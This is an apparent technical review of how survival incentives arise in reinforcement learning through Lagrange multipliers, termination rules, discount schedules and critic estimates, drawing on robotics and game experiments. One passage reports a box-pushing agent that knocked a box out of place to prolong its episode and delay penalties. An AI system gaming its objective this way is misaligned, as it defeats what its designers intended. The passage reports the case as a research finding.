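If the requirement is 0.80 and the robot always uses the best gait for the current weight η, then η climbs to 3.05 in 107 updates. The robot then switches to the careful gait, which exceeds the requirement, so η falls below 3.05 and the robot returns to the fast gait. It ends up using the fast gait for about one update in eight. Survival averages the required 0.80, although neither gait has that survival probability.

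### When the weight stops growing

Suppose some policy exceeds the requirement by a margin δ and earns a scaled return of J_0, and no policy earns more than J_max. A policy that breaks the requirement then scores at most J_max, while the safe one scores at least J_0 + ηδ. Once

η > (J_max − J_0)/δ

the best policy for the current weight must meet the requirement, so the weight has no reason to rise further. For the shuttling robot this ceiling is about 25, well above the 3.05 it needs.

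*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the optimal multiplier is bounded whenever such a margin exists. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) proves a bound that holds at every update, however long training runs, but its analysis uses average violations instead of the noisy ones measured in real training.

If no policy can meet the requirement, the optimal multiplier is infinite, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes. If the shuttling robot has to reach 0.95, even its careful gait falls short by 0.11. Once the robot has switched to that gait, the multiplier keeps rising by 0.011 per update until training ends, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change.

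Such a requirement is easy to set by accident. At γ = 0.99, S can reach 0.95 only if the chance of failing at each step is below about 1 in 1,900. A robot with an unavoidable 1% chance of falling at each step cannot achieve an S above about 0.50.

The weight can also grow because the agent hasn't learned the task yet. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) requires a minimum level of task success and minimises a cost such as effort. An untrained agent doesn't meet the requirement, so the weight grows at the start and makes the agent concentrate on succeeding. This helps up to a point, but large values and large swings in the weight can destabilise learning. The weight on a survival requirement would grow in the same way for a robot that has not yet learned to stand.

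### Why the weight overshoots

In the shuttling example the robot changed its gait at once, but a real agent takes many updates to respond. Suppose survival stays at S = 0.80 for 200 updates, then improves steadily to 0.95 over the next 200. The weight keeps rising during the improvement because the agent is still below the requirement. It gains another 1.5 and peaks at 4.5 when the agent first complies, which is also when the pressure to survive is highest.

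*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control theory to explain this oscillation. The standard update to the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, adds up all past violations. This is integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates around its target. In one of the paper's tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Proofs that the standard method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that the agent may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

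Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so it disappears as soon as the agent complies. The other depends on how fast the violation is changing, so it can react before the agent reaches the limit. The equations are those of a spring, and the proportional term adds friction. Together, the two terms damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards.

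Adding the two terms did not eliminate the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) shows that the standard update and the one with these terms are special cases of a more general controller, which also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This controller reduced the oscillation further in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers methods that use a network to set a different multiplier for each state. These methods are even less stable, because the network can penalise safe states near a hazard and lose penalties that are still needed.

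### Ending the episode at the first violation

A designer can avoid multipliers by making violations end the episode. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* turns this common trick into a general method for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which formally describe environments. When the total cost exceeds the limit, the agent moves to an absorbing state and receives a final reward r_e. The paper proves that if r_e is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original constrained problem, because r_e makes every policy that breaks the limit worse than the best compliant one.

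The condition on r_e matters because ending the episode only removes future reward. The parcel robot already loses its delivery when it slips on the wet ramp, but the shortcut is still the better route. A slip would need a penalty of about 15 points before the robot chose the safe route. Where future rewards are large and positive, a much milder r_e is enough.

The paper also proves that early termination can reduce the experience an agent needs, since the agent need not learn what to do in forbidden states. But the agent may then see little of its environment. In a maze with lava, for example, an agent that moves randomly and dies when it touches the lava stays near its starting point. To address this, the paper uses a recurrent network that summarises recent steps and helps the agent generalise to unfamiliar states.

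With this network, the method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on each maze, and a Lagrangian version of PPO succeeded in 3 of 10 on the easy maze and 1 of 10 on the hard one. These results don't show how much early termination contributed, because the network changed too. In a separate test where every episode began in the same place, the network accounted for a large share of the improvement.

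Some tasks allow some cost, such as 25 contacts with a hazard per episode. The agent should then have access to how much of its allowance remains. The paper tested this on a navigation task with a simulated car, and also tested ending the episode at the first contact. The stricter rule gave lower cost and higher reward, presumably because it is easier to learn.

### Terminations that are only partial

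Ending an episode at any constraint violation doesn't work for legged robots, because they have too many constraints. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 constraint terms, covering joint torque, collisions, foot forces and gait style. An untrained robot always breaks at least one of them, so every episode would end immediately.

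Their method, Constraints as Terminations, lets a violation end the episode with a probability δ. The simulation doesn't actually stop. Instead, the training code multiplies the current reward and everything after it by 1 − δ, so the agent can still learn how to recover. For each constraint,

δ = p_max × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation)

and the code uses the highest δ among all the constraints. The largest recent violation is a moving average over batches of experience, and the fraction cannot exceed 1.

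For example, if the torque limit is 3 newton-metres and a joint reaches 3.6, the excess is 0.6. With a largest recent excess of 1.2 and p_max of 0.25, δ = 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. If the robot later improves and its largest recent excess drops to 0.6, the same violation gives δ = 0.25. The penalty for a given violation therefore grows as the robot improves, even though the torque limit and p_max stay the same.

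Chane-Sane and colleagues also raise p_max on purpose, from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, for constraints that the robot may break while it explores. For a robot that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and always commits the worst recent violation, the increase cuts the value of an endless run from 16 to 2.9, compared with 100 for a robot that complies. For collisions and foot forces, they set p_max to 1 from the start.

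On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average return of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The researchers' own reimplementation of a rival method that penalises violations earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Setting p_max to 1 for every constraint gave a return of zero, and so did ending the future reward at any violation, as in the maze experiments. The gradual version evidently made learning possible here.

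They then tested the policies on the real robot with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The robot crossed 79% of the obstacles and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. But it succeeded only 42.5% of the time when it had to climb the stairs sideways. Often it would not step onto them at all, which is one way to avoid violations. When the speed command was also a constraint, standing still counted as a violation. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.7% of the time across all obstacles.

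Like any state-dependent discount, this discourages violations only if the future reward is positive. A follow-up, *SoloParkour* (2024), adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step to keep rewards positive, and sets negative totals to zero. Termination would therefore deprive the robot of both its future progress reward and an ordinary alive bonus.

### A constant reward as a multiplier

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, connect these partial terminations to the Lagrange multiplier. They give each state and action a continuation probability α, which in their experiments is

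α = exp(−λ × total size of the violations on this step)

With no violation α is 1. At λ = 0.2, a total violation of 0.5 gives α = 0.905. Training then uses a transformed reward, αr, and a transformed discount, γα, so the critic's target is

target = α × r + γα × V(s′)

This is a state-dependent discount, except that α also reduces the reward on the current step. Constraints as Terminations is a special case with a different formula for α.

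Written out from the start, the scaled return is

(1 − γ) × E[α_0 r_0 + γ α_0 α_1 r_1 + γ^2 α_0 α_1 α_2 r_2 + …]

Now add a constant η to every reward. The return rises by

η × (1 − γ) × E[α_0 + γ α_0 α_1 + γ^2 α_0 α_1 α_2 + …] = η × S

because the product of the α's up to step t is the chance that the agent has survived that step, and S is the discounted average of these chances. If the requirement is S ≥ ρ, subtracting the constant ηρ gives exactly the Lagrangian from the start of this section, with the return now counting only rewards that the agent survives to collect.

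The multiplier and the alive bonus are therefore the same number. Most constrained methods need a second critic to estimate the constrained quantity, but here the usual critic can learn from the reward r + η. A second critic is necessary only if η changes during training, because updating η requires an estimate of S.

The theorem also shows that a multiplier of zero doesn't imply a survival weight of zero. The humanoids' reward of 1 − effort is an example. For any cost f, the reward 1 − f gives a scaled return of

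S − (1 − γ) × E[α_0 f_0 + γ α_0 α_1 f_1 + …]

which has a survival weight of 1 before anyone adds a multiplier. With the reward −f, the designer would need η = 1 to get the same objective. With 2 − f, the weight would be 2. In general the survival weight is η plus whatever constant the reward already contains, so a log of η alone could show zero throughout training while the agent is under strong pressure to survive.

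### What happens after a violation

The theory does not specify what termination means when the simulation keeps running. Milosevic and colleagues give two interpretations. In the first, the agent enters an absorbing state and makes no more decisions. In the second, which they call virtual termination, the agent keeps acting but gets no credit for later rewards.

The absorbing-state and virtual-termination readings give the same return, but they differ in a penalty that the learning algorithm adds to discourage the policy from moving too far from a reference policy. With an absorbing state, the penalty stops when the agent fails, whereas with virtual termination it still applies afterward.

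If the reference policy picks uniformly among n actions, the average penalty per decision is κ × (log n − H), where κ sets the penalty's strength and H is the policy's entropy. This is equivalent to an entropy bonus of κH and a constant penalty of κ log n. Soft Actor-Critic omits the constant penalty. In an endless task, the omission doesn't change how policies rank, because the constant lowers every policy's return by the same amount. In a task with an absorbing state, an agent that survives longer incurs the constant penalty more times, so omitting it adds an alive bonus of κ log n per decision.

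Milosevic and colleagues show the effect with a single state and two actions. Continuing gives a reward of 0.4, and ending the episode gives none. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the penalty per decision is log 2 = 0.69, which is more than the reward for continuing. The best policy then continues with probability 0.707, and its episodes last three or four decisions on average. Without the penalty, the best policy continues with probability 0.984, and its episodes last about 60 decisions on average.

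The effect was less clear in larger tasks. The absorbing-state algorithm performed similarly with and without the fee on most of the eight simulated control tasks tested. On a four-legged robot, however, leaving out the fee reduced the average return from 2,779 to 1,895, and results varied much more between runs.

### Muscle-driven humanoids

The main experiment used three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 − effort, with effort scaled between 0 and 1, and η was fixed at zero. The other requirements for a human-looking gait became limits that affected α. The humanoid had to walk at between 1.085 and 1.315 metres per second, keep the force on each foot below 1.3 times its body weight, use no more than a third of its muscles at once and avoid straining its joints. The strength λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million steps.

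Milosevic and colleagues compared virtual termination with Effort Weight Adaptation, an existing method that works much like a multiplier, raising the penalty on effort while the humanoid walks well and lowering it otherwise. They scored both methods on gait match, which compares the humanoid's joint angles and ground forces with recordings of healthy people. Each result is the average of three runs, taken at the point in training where that average was highest.

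| Humanoid | Gait match, virtual termination | Best point (million steps) | Gait match, Effort Weight Adaptation | Best point (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, two dimensions | 75.9% | 4 | 75.8% | 20 |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 31 | 69.3% | 41 |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 21 | 64.6% | 90 |

The methods walked about equally well. The difference on the largest model was small compared with the variation between runs, which was 2.1 points for virtual termination and 4.7 for the other method. Milosevic and colleagues warn against reading the earlier best points as a measure of learning speed, because gait match declined after its peak and neither method was trained to improve it. Both methods also benefited from long searches for the limits that gave the best gait match.

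Stability is the better-supported advantage of virtual termination. It reached steady walking within 5 to 10 million steps on all three models, while the competing method's results varied as its weights changed. In a simpler version of the task, methods that adjusted a multiplier with the terms from Stooke and colleagues also fluctuated much more than virtual termination, even after tuning.

### Optimising survival alone

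If the constant in 1 − effort gives survival a weight of 1, a larger weight might improve survival. Milosevic and colleagues tested the extreme case with survival-only runs on the 22-muscle humanoid, as though the weight were infinite. The table compares these with runs on the normal reward.

| Measure | Normal reward | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability, measured | 0.691 | 0.683 |
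| Survival probability, critic's estimate | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| Task reward per step | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length (maximum 1,000) | 922 | 935 |

Survival may have stayed flat because it was already near the humanoid's maximum, or because both versions got stuck in similar local optima. The test covers one model with three runs of each version, which isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

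The result suggests how an automatic multiplier could fail. If an engineer required a survival probability of 0.95 here, the agent would stay at about 0.69, and with a step size of 0.1, η would rise by 0.026 per update without improving anything.

The critic's error would be a problem even with a reasonable requirement. Milosevic and colleagues propose updating η using a critic's estimate of survival, and this critic's estimate was about 0.09 too low. If the requirement were 0.65, the humanoid would meet it, but η would keep rising because the critic's estimate would be 0.60.

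### Where survival and a cost budget disagree

Many safety tasks set a budget for total cost, in which every contact with a hazard counts the same. Survival doesn't measure total cost. If λ = 0.9 and each contact counts as 1, the first contact multiplies everything that follows by 0.41. After five contacts only 1.1% is left, so a policy likely to make five contacts has little to gain by avoiding a sixth.

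Milosevic and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. If one run in ten has a cost of 10 at the start, S is about 0.9. If the cost in those runs is 1,000 instead, S is still about 0.9, but the expected cost rises from 1 to 100. Under a budget, whether an action is allowed also depends on past costs. An action with a cost of 1 may be allowed for an agent that has incurred no cost and forbidden for one that has reached its limit, while α is the same for both.

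If accumulated violations follow an exponential distribution starting from zero, with mean τ, the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ), so each of the two measures can be calculated from the other. Milosevic and colleagues checked this on agents trained without any constraint. A fitted constant that should have been 100 was 77 for a four-legged robot and 81 for a running cheetah, but only 21 for CarButton, in which a car has to reach the right button while avoiding obstacles.

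They then trained both versions of their method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Rewards there can be negative, so they fixed η at 0.1. Virtual termination stayed within the budget on six of the eight tasks. On CarButton its cost was 303, compared with 250 for the same algorithm without constraints. No method met the budget there within 1 million steps, but the best of the others had a cost of 32.

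The absorbing-state version did not improve steadily on CarButton as λ increased:

| λ, fixed throughout training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.3 | 232 |
| 0.05 | −0.1 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 137 |

At the lowest setting, the car drove well but did not avoid the hazards. At 0.1 it avoided them but achieved nothing, and at higher settings it failed at both. The mismatch between survival and cost probably contributed, but it may not be the only reason, because CarButton is hard for every method.

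### What the method leaves untested

None of this guarantees that an agent will avoid a dangerous action, because a low α makes an action less attractive but doesn't forbid it. Where safety has to be certain, Milosevic and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

They do prove a weaker guarantee. The chance that accumulated violations have reached b by the random time is at most

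(1 − S)/(1 − e^(−λb))

For the 22-muscle humanoid, with S = 0.69 and λ = 0.2, the chance of an accumulated violation of 5 or more is therefore at most 49%. To lower this limit to 5%, S would have to be about 0.97.

The automatic update of the multiplier η also remains largely untested. η stayed at 0 in the humanoid experiments and at 0.1 in Safety Gymnasium. Only λ changed during training, which alters what counts as survival rather than how much weight survival gets. Milosevic and colleagues leave a full test of the η update, across different survival requirements, to future work.

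## Why survival weights rise during training

A Lagrange multiplier rises because the training code contains a rule for raising it. Most training runs have no such rule, yet the estimated loss of reward from ending an episode is often far larger late in training than at the start. This can happen because the critic's estimates are becoming more accurate under an unchanged objective, because the policy has improved and an ending now forfeits more reward, or because an engineer changed the objective partway through, for instance by raising the discount factor. Strictly, only a change of objective alters the survival weight, while a better critic or policy alters the estimated loss, which the policy responds to in training.

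### A critic that starts at zero

The critic's target is r + γV(s′) if the agent survives a step and r if it falls, so surviving adds γV(s′). Unless the engineer has added a penalty for falling, the incentive to survive comes entirely from the critic's estimate for the next state. An untrained critic usually gives estimates near zero, so surviving adds little to the target at first.

Now let the reward be 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and suppose that all states look alike and the agent doesn't fall. If training goes through the states in sweeps, each sweep replaces V with 1 + 0.99V. Starting from zero, the estimate after k sweeps is

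V_k = 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−1) = (1 − 0.99^k)/(1 − 0.99)

This gives 1 after the first sweep, 9.6 after 10, 63.4 after 100 and 99.3 after 500, approaching 100. The survival weight in the objective was 100 throughout, and neither the reward nor the policy changed.

In practice, critics move only part of the way towards each target, which slows the growth. Many algorithms speed it up by summing several observed rewards before they bootstrap. With ten-step targets, 10 sweeps are enough to reach 63.4.

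With a reward of −1 per step, the same sum gives −9.6, −63.4 and eventually −100, so the incentive to end the episode grows at the same rate. A fixed penalty for falling can therefore stop working partway through training. In this example, a penalty of 50 deters falling for about 70 sweeps, after which the critic assigns falling a higher value than continuing. In *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) write that a larger penalty is the quick fix when the average episode length collapses to nearly zero, but that it needs tuning for each task and can fail as the values shift.

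Pardo and colleagues plotted a critic's estimates during training on a pole-balancing task. When the agent could see how much time remained, its critic quickly learned accurate values, which declined as the time limit approached. The ordinary agent's critic slowly learned a single average. For a constant reward of 1, the true value with k steps left is V_k, as above, so an agent that sees the remaining time loses only 9.6 if the episode ends ten steps before the limit, however long it has trained.

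### Better policies have more to lose

The table assumes an accurate critic. It applies the earlier formula r/(1 − γq), where q is the chance of surviving a step, to a robot like Hopper at γ = 0.99. The reward r is an alive bonus of 1 plus the robot's forward speed.

| Policy | Reward per step | Chance of falling per step | Value from the bonus | Value from moving forward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
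| Stumbles | 1 + 0.5 | 5% | 16.8 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| Walks | 1 + 1 | 1% | 50.3 | 50.3 | 100.5 |
| Runs | 1 + 2 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 182.0 | 273.0 |

The bonus has a survival weight of 100 in every row, but the expected bonus lost when an episode ends rises from 17 to 91, because a robot that seldom falls can expect to collect it for longer. The expected loss of forward reward rises even more. For the running robot, the bonus accounts for only a third of the loss from a fall.

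The critic's estimate also has to adjust to these changes. If it has settled at 100 for the walking robot and the robot then learns to run, another 100 sweeps raise the estimate only to about 216.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, describe a coding choice that does more harm as the policy improves. They train a 1/10-scale racing car on a real track. After a collision, a separate controller drives the car back to a usable position and it continues. Training code commonly treats the collision as a termination, like the emergency stops that Pronovost and colleagues studied, and so discards all the reward the car could collect afterwards. Honda and colleagues call this loss the hidden collision penalty because it isn't in the reward function, and they note that it varies during training with the policy's value.

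If driving after the recovery is worth G and the recovery takes τ steps, the lost time costs (1 − γ^τ)G, whereas a termination costs the full G. The car makes 20 decisions per second and its reward is its normalised speed, minus a penalty for collisions. Take γ = 0.99 and a recovery of two seconds, or 40 steps, as an illustration:

| Average reward per step | Value of driving on | Cost of the lost time | Cost if the collision is terminal | Hidden penalty |
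|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 6.6 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 19.9 | 60 | 40.1 |

Some of this growth is correct, because a faster car loses more while stopped against a wall. The rest is an error that triples as the car improves. Faster recovery makes the error even larger. If recovery takes one second, the hidden penalty for the faster car is 49.

This matters in racing because the fastest line runs close to the walls. ReBound bootstraps from the state after the recovery and discounts that state's value according to how long the recovery took. Combined with a method for stabilising the critic, it produced substantially faster driving than the usual approaches, both in simulation and on the real car. Honda and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of counting the whole recovery as one step. This penalises collisions too little, and they say the resulting overestimates make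 learning unstable.

### Schedules that lengthen the horizon

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of a constant reward of 1 from 100 to 1,000. The survival weight of any alive bonus also rises tenfold. This changes the objective, even though the reward function stays the same. The critic's estimate then has to rise again toward the new value. Starting from 100, it reaches 186 after 100 sweeps and 669 after 1,000.

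Engineers raise γ gradually because a high value from the start can make training unstable, as errors in one state's estimate spread through many others. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Atari games with a neural-network version of Q-learning. After every 250,000 steps they applied

new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ)

Each scheduled increase in the discount factor γ raises 1/(1 − γ), the survival weight of a constant reward of 1, by about 2%. γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, so it must have started near 0.95, and the weight grew from about 20 to 100.

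At that point, the rising γ had produced a higher average score than a constant γ of 0.99 in four of five games. The clearest gain was in Q*bert, where the average was 13,031 with the rising γ and 7,960 with the constant one. In Seaquest the averages were 6,095 and 4,072, but the rising γ came out ahead only because two of its five runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored about 2,570, less than any run with the constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low discount factor reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a local optimum.

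After 50 million steps, most of the benefit had disappeared unless the learning rate also changed. When γ kept rising past 0.99, scores dropped severely and the critic greatly overestimated values. The estimated loss from ending an episode was then growing partly because the agent looked further ahead and partly because of this overestimation.

OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. This lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes, and would have raised the survival weight of a constant reward of 1 from 500 to 3,333. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports a separate test in which a skilled agent resumed training with longer horizons. Its win rate improved up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. Characters in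 Dota return some time after they die, so death doesn't end the game. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can learn from distant rewards, but little evidence about whether agents try to prolong their episodes.

Other schedules start lower or climb more slowly. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) starts a robot arm at γ = 0 and reaches the final value after 10,000 iterations, to keep the untrained network's random overestimates out of the targets. At γ = 0 surviving adds nothing to the target, whatever the critic's estimate. *POMRL* (2022) adapts a schedule in which γ depends on the amount of data T:

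γ = 1 − 1/T^(1/5)

The survival weight of a constant reward of 1 is then the fifth root of T. It reaches 10 at T = 100,000 and 100 only at T = 10 billion.

Lengthening the horizon can also cause problems. In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), an agent had to move boxes to their targets. Raising the horizon from 50 to 100 and then 150 steps did not speed up training as intended, because the agent could not make progress on a new sub-goal until its value function had adjusted to the new horizon. One agent, whose returns included rewards from after the episode ended, used the second box to knock the first out of place. This prolonged the episode and delayed the negative rewards at the start of the next one.

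A learned discount, such as DreamerV2's, can rise without a schedule because it includes the predicted chance that the episode continues, which increases as the policy becomes safer. The underlying objective stays the same.

### Penalties that follow the robot's progress

Robot engineers often start with small penalties and increase them as the robot improves. *OmniH2O* (2024), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, multiplies every negative reward by a scale that starts at 0.5. The scale shrinks by 0.01% per update while the average episode is shorter than 40 steps and grows by 0.01% while it is longer than 120, up to a maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes at least 6,900 updates. The termination penalty is 250 at full scale, so it starts at 125.

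This looks like a survival weight that doubles as episodes lengthen, but the same scale also multiplies the penalties a robot receives while it is alive. Suppose that, at full scale, these average P per step, that positive rewards average R, and that the scale is s. At γ = 0.99, the cost of ending for a robot that would otherwise keep going is

99 × (R − sP) + 250s

A larger s makes ending the episode worse for the robot only if P is below about 2.5. At full scale, a single joint beyond its position limit incurs a penalty of 125 per step, so the schedule probably makes ending less bad for a robot that is still making mistakes. The termination penalty is also small compared with the reward at stake. Perfect tracking earns 164 per step, which makes the first term about 16,200 if there are no other rewards or penalties.

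*CLOT* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), another system for remote control of humanoids, uses a scale that never shrinks. It starts at 0.05 and grows by 0.0003% per update while the robot completes enough of its reference motions, reaching its maximum of 1 after about a million such updates. If the scale applies to every listed penalty, the penalty for early termination grows from 10 to 200. *CLOT* also raises a "termination scale" from 0.8 to 4. If this multiplies the same penalty, the penalty grows from 8 to 800. The alive bonus is only 0.2 per step, equivalent to a survival weight of 20 at γ = 0.99.

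Schedules can also change what ends an episode. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) ends an episode when a robot hand strays too far from a reference motion. The limits start about 43% looser than their final values and gradually tighten. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns on termination conditions after a set number of iterations. In some tasks, the count starts when the robot first manages to follow its reference. Either change would shorten an unchanged policy's episodes and make the incentive to survive apply to more of its behaviour.

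What an agent must do to survive can change during training even when the termination rules stay the same. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends if the robot's foot moves more than 5 centimetres on the board. This was the main cause of termination early in training, and the loss of future reward taught the robot to plant its foot. Once the robot could travel farther, more episodes ended because the board left the permitted area, and the same loss taught it where to go.

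Zhao and colleagues try to keep the cost of ending steady. They normalise the rewards by their recent scale, and when a robot falls, they use the target

r + γV(last state) − 5

The method adds 5 for a good ending and nothing for a time limit. If the last state's value is close to the value of the state the robot would have reached by staying up, the two cancel and the net penalty for a fall is 5, however high the critic's estimates have grown. In five runs of each approach on a humanoid learning to stand up, more episodes lasted until the time limit with this method than with a hand-tuned penalty, and the results varied less between runs.

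They also say that the 5 amounts to 500 in value at γ = 0.99. This is correct for a state from which the robot always falls, because the state's value is part of its own target and so is lowered repeatedly. If the robot recovers on half its visits, the state's value drops by only about 5. They acknowledge that errors in the critic's estimates for final states also feed back into training. Kobayashi's deliberately low value after termination addresses the same sinking of values, though Kobayashi concedes that its design is partly heuristic.

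### A critic that amplifies its own estimates

If a growing critic raises the cost of ending, feeding the critic's estimates back into the reward might raise it further. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do this to speed up learning. Their potential function is η times the current value estimate, so the shaping reward is γηV(s′) − ηV(s) and the full target becomes

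r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s)

If the episode ends and the final potential is zero, the target is r − ηV(s). Surviving therefore adds γ(1 + η)V(s′) to the target. At η = 2, this is three times what it would add without shaping, given the same value estimate.

The estimates themselves shrink, however. If V_0 is the value in the original task, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the shaped values settle at V_0/(1 + η). Surviving then adds

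γ(1 + η) × V_0/(1 + η) = γV_0

which is the same as without shaping. The table uses the earlier example with a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and η = 2.

| Sweeps | Ordinary estimate | Added by surviving | Shaped estimate | Added by surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 31.7 | 94.3 |
| Limit | 100 | 99 | 33.3 | 99 |

The shaping makes the value lost by ending an episode grow sooner but doesn't raise its limit, although a plot of the first 100 sweeps could easily suggest that it does. This result depends on setting the final potential to zero. If the code instead set it to η times the critic's estimate, surviving would eventually add only about 33.

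The proof of convergence requires |η| + γ|1 + η| to be below 1. For positive η this means

η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The best overall setting in the Atari experiments was about 2, some 400 times higher. Endings show why the limit matters. In a state that always leads to an ending, with a reward of 1 and η = 2, each full sweep replaces V with 1 − 2V. The estimates run 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, with ever larger swings. If each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, it settles at one-third, as it should.

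Atari agents learn in small steps, so they can plausibly tolerate a much larger η than the proof allows. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for the simplest form of value learning, the shaping has the same effect as dividing the rewards and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. Their Atari agents use a more complicated update, but part of the benefit may still come simply from learning faster.

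The researchers tested 40 games with five runs per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance, with gains above 10% in 21 games and losses in 6. For the comparison of individual games, they picked the best of six values of η after seeing the scores, so luck accounts for some of those gains. It is also unclear from the scores whether the agents survived longer.

### The cost compared with everything else

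An agent doesn't necessarily become more cautious as the reward it would lose by ending the episode grows. If every reward is ten times larger, that loss is ten times larger, but so is the reward the agent could gain by taking a risk.

Suppose a risky action earns g more immediately and adds p to the chance of falling. The agent prefers it if

g > p × γV(s′)

With g = 0.5, p = 1% and the constant reward of 1, the right-hand side is 0.09 after 10 sweeps and 0.63 after 100. The agent takes the risk at first and starts to refuse it after about 70 sweeps. Its choice changes because the immediate gain counts in full from the first update, while the estimated loss of future reward grows slowly. If the gain were also far in the future, the critic would have to learn both the gain and the loss, and the agent might never change its choice.

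The same test applies to a better policy. When the robot in the earlier table goes from walking to running, the largest risk worth taking for a gain of 0.5 drops from 0.50% to 0.18%. If risky moves also earned 2.7 times as much, the threshold would stay at 0.50%.

A higher γ can change choices even when the gain from taking a risk lasts, as with the shuttling robot's faster but riskier gait. At γ = 0.9, the fast gait is worth 20.7 and the careful one 18.3. At γ = 0.99, the fast gait is worth 50.4 and the careful one 100.5. The robot should switch to the careful gait at γ ≈ 0.935, so a schedule that raises γ past this point makes it more careful.

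*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a racing agent given a fixed penalty for touching a wall either ignored it or braked to a standstill, depending on the penalty's relative size. A penalty proportional to the car's kinetic energy, which changes with its speed, fixed the problem.

Some algorithms remove the common scale themselves. Many versions of PPO compute an advantage for each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected. They then subtract the average advantage in the batch and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose 1% of the steps in a batch are falls:

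| Gap between falls and other steps | Standard deviation within each group | Normalised advantage of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −1.9 |
| 100 | 5 | −8.9 |
| 100 | 50 | −1.9 |

Raising only the penalty for falling tenfold makes the push away from falling 4.6 times as strong, while raising all rewards and penalties tenfold leaves it unchanged. When 1% of steps are falls, the normalised advantage can't go below about −10, however large the penalty. If falls drop to 0.1% of steps, the bound moves to −32, but because there are a tenth as many falls, the largest possible total push is only about a third as strong.

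Algorithms with an entropy reward are a partial exception. Higher values make the policy less random unless the temperature rises too, so their absolute scale can affect what the agent does.

### What makes the cost shrink

Several ordinary features of training, such as time limits, lower survival weights instead. In one of Pardo and colleagues' test tasks, a car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of moving forward, while overtaking gives it an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one place from the exit, with unlimited time and no discounting, waiting is better because the car is sure to get out eventually. With only one step left, overtaking is better because a collision is no worse than failing to exit in time.

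Engineers sometimes fade out a safety reward. *Visceral Machines* (2018) trained a simulated car whose episodes ended at a collision. At first the car's only reward was an intrinsic one based on physiological responses to danger, but by episode 95 this made up less than 2% of the total. Because of the early emphasis on safety, the car quickly learned not to crash, and its episodes were longer than with the alternatives. This result doesn't support the idea that lasting caution needs a growing survival weight, though it covers only one driving task.

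A more accurate critic can also lower the estimated loss from ending an episode, even as the policy improves. François-Lavet and colleagues found that estimated values fell when they stopped raising γ and kept lowering the learning rate, a sign that the overestimates were shrinking. Scores improved at the same time. When they varied both γ and the learning rate, the average Seaquest score after 50 million steps was 16,124, compared with 6,016 when they varied only γ.

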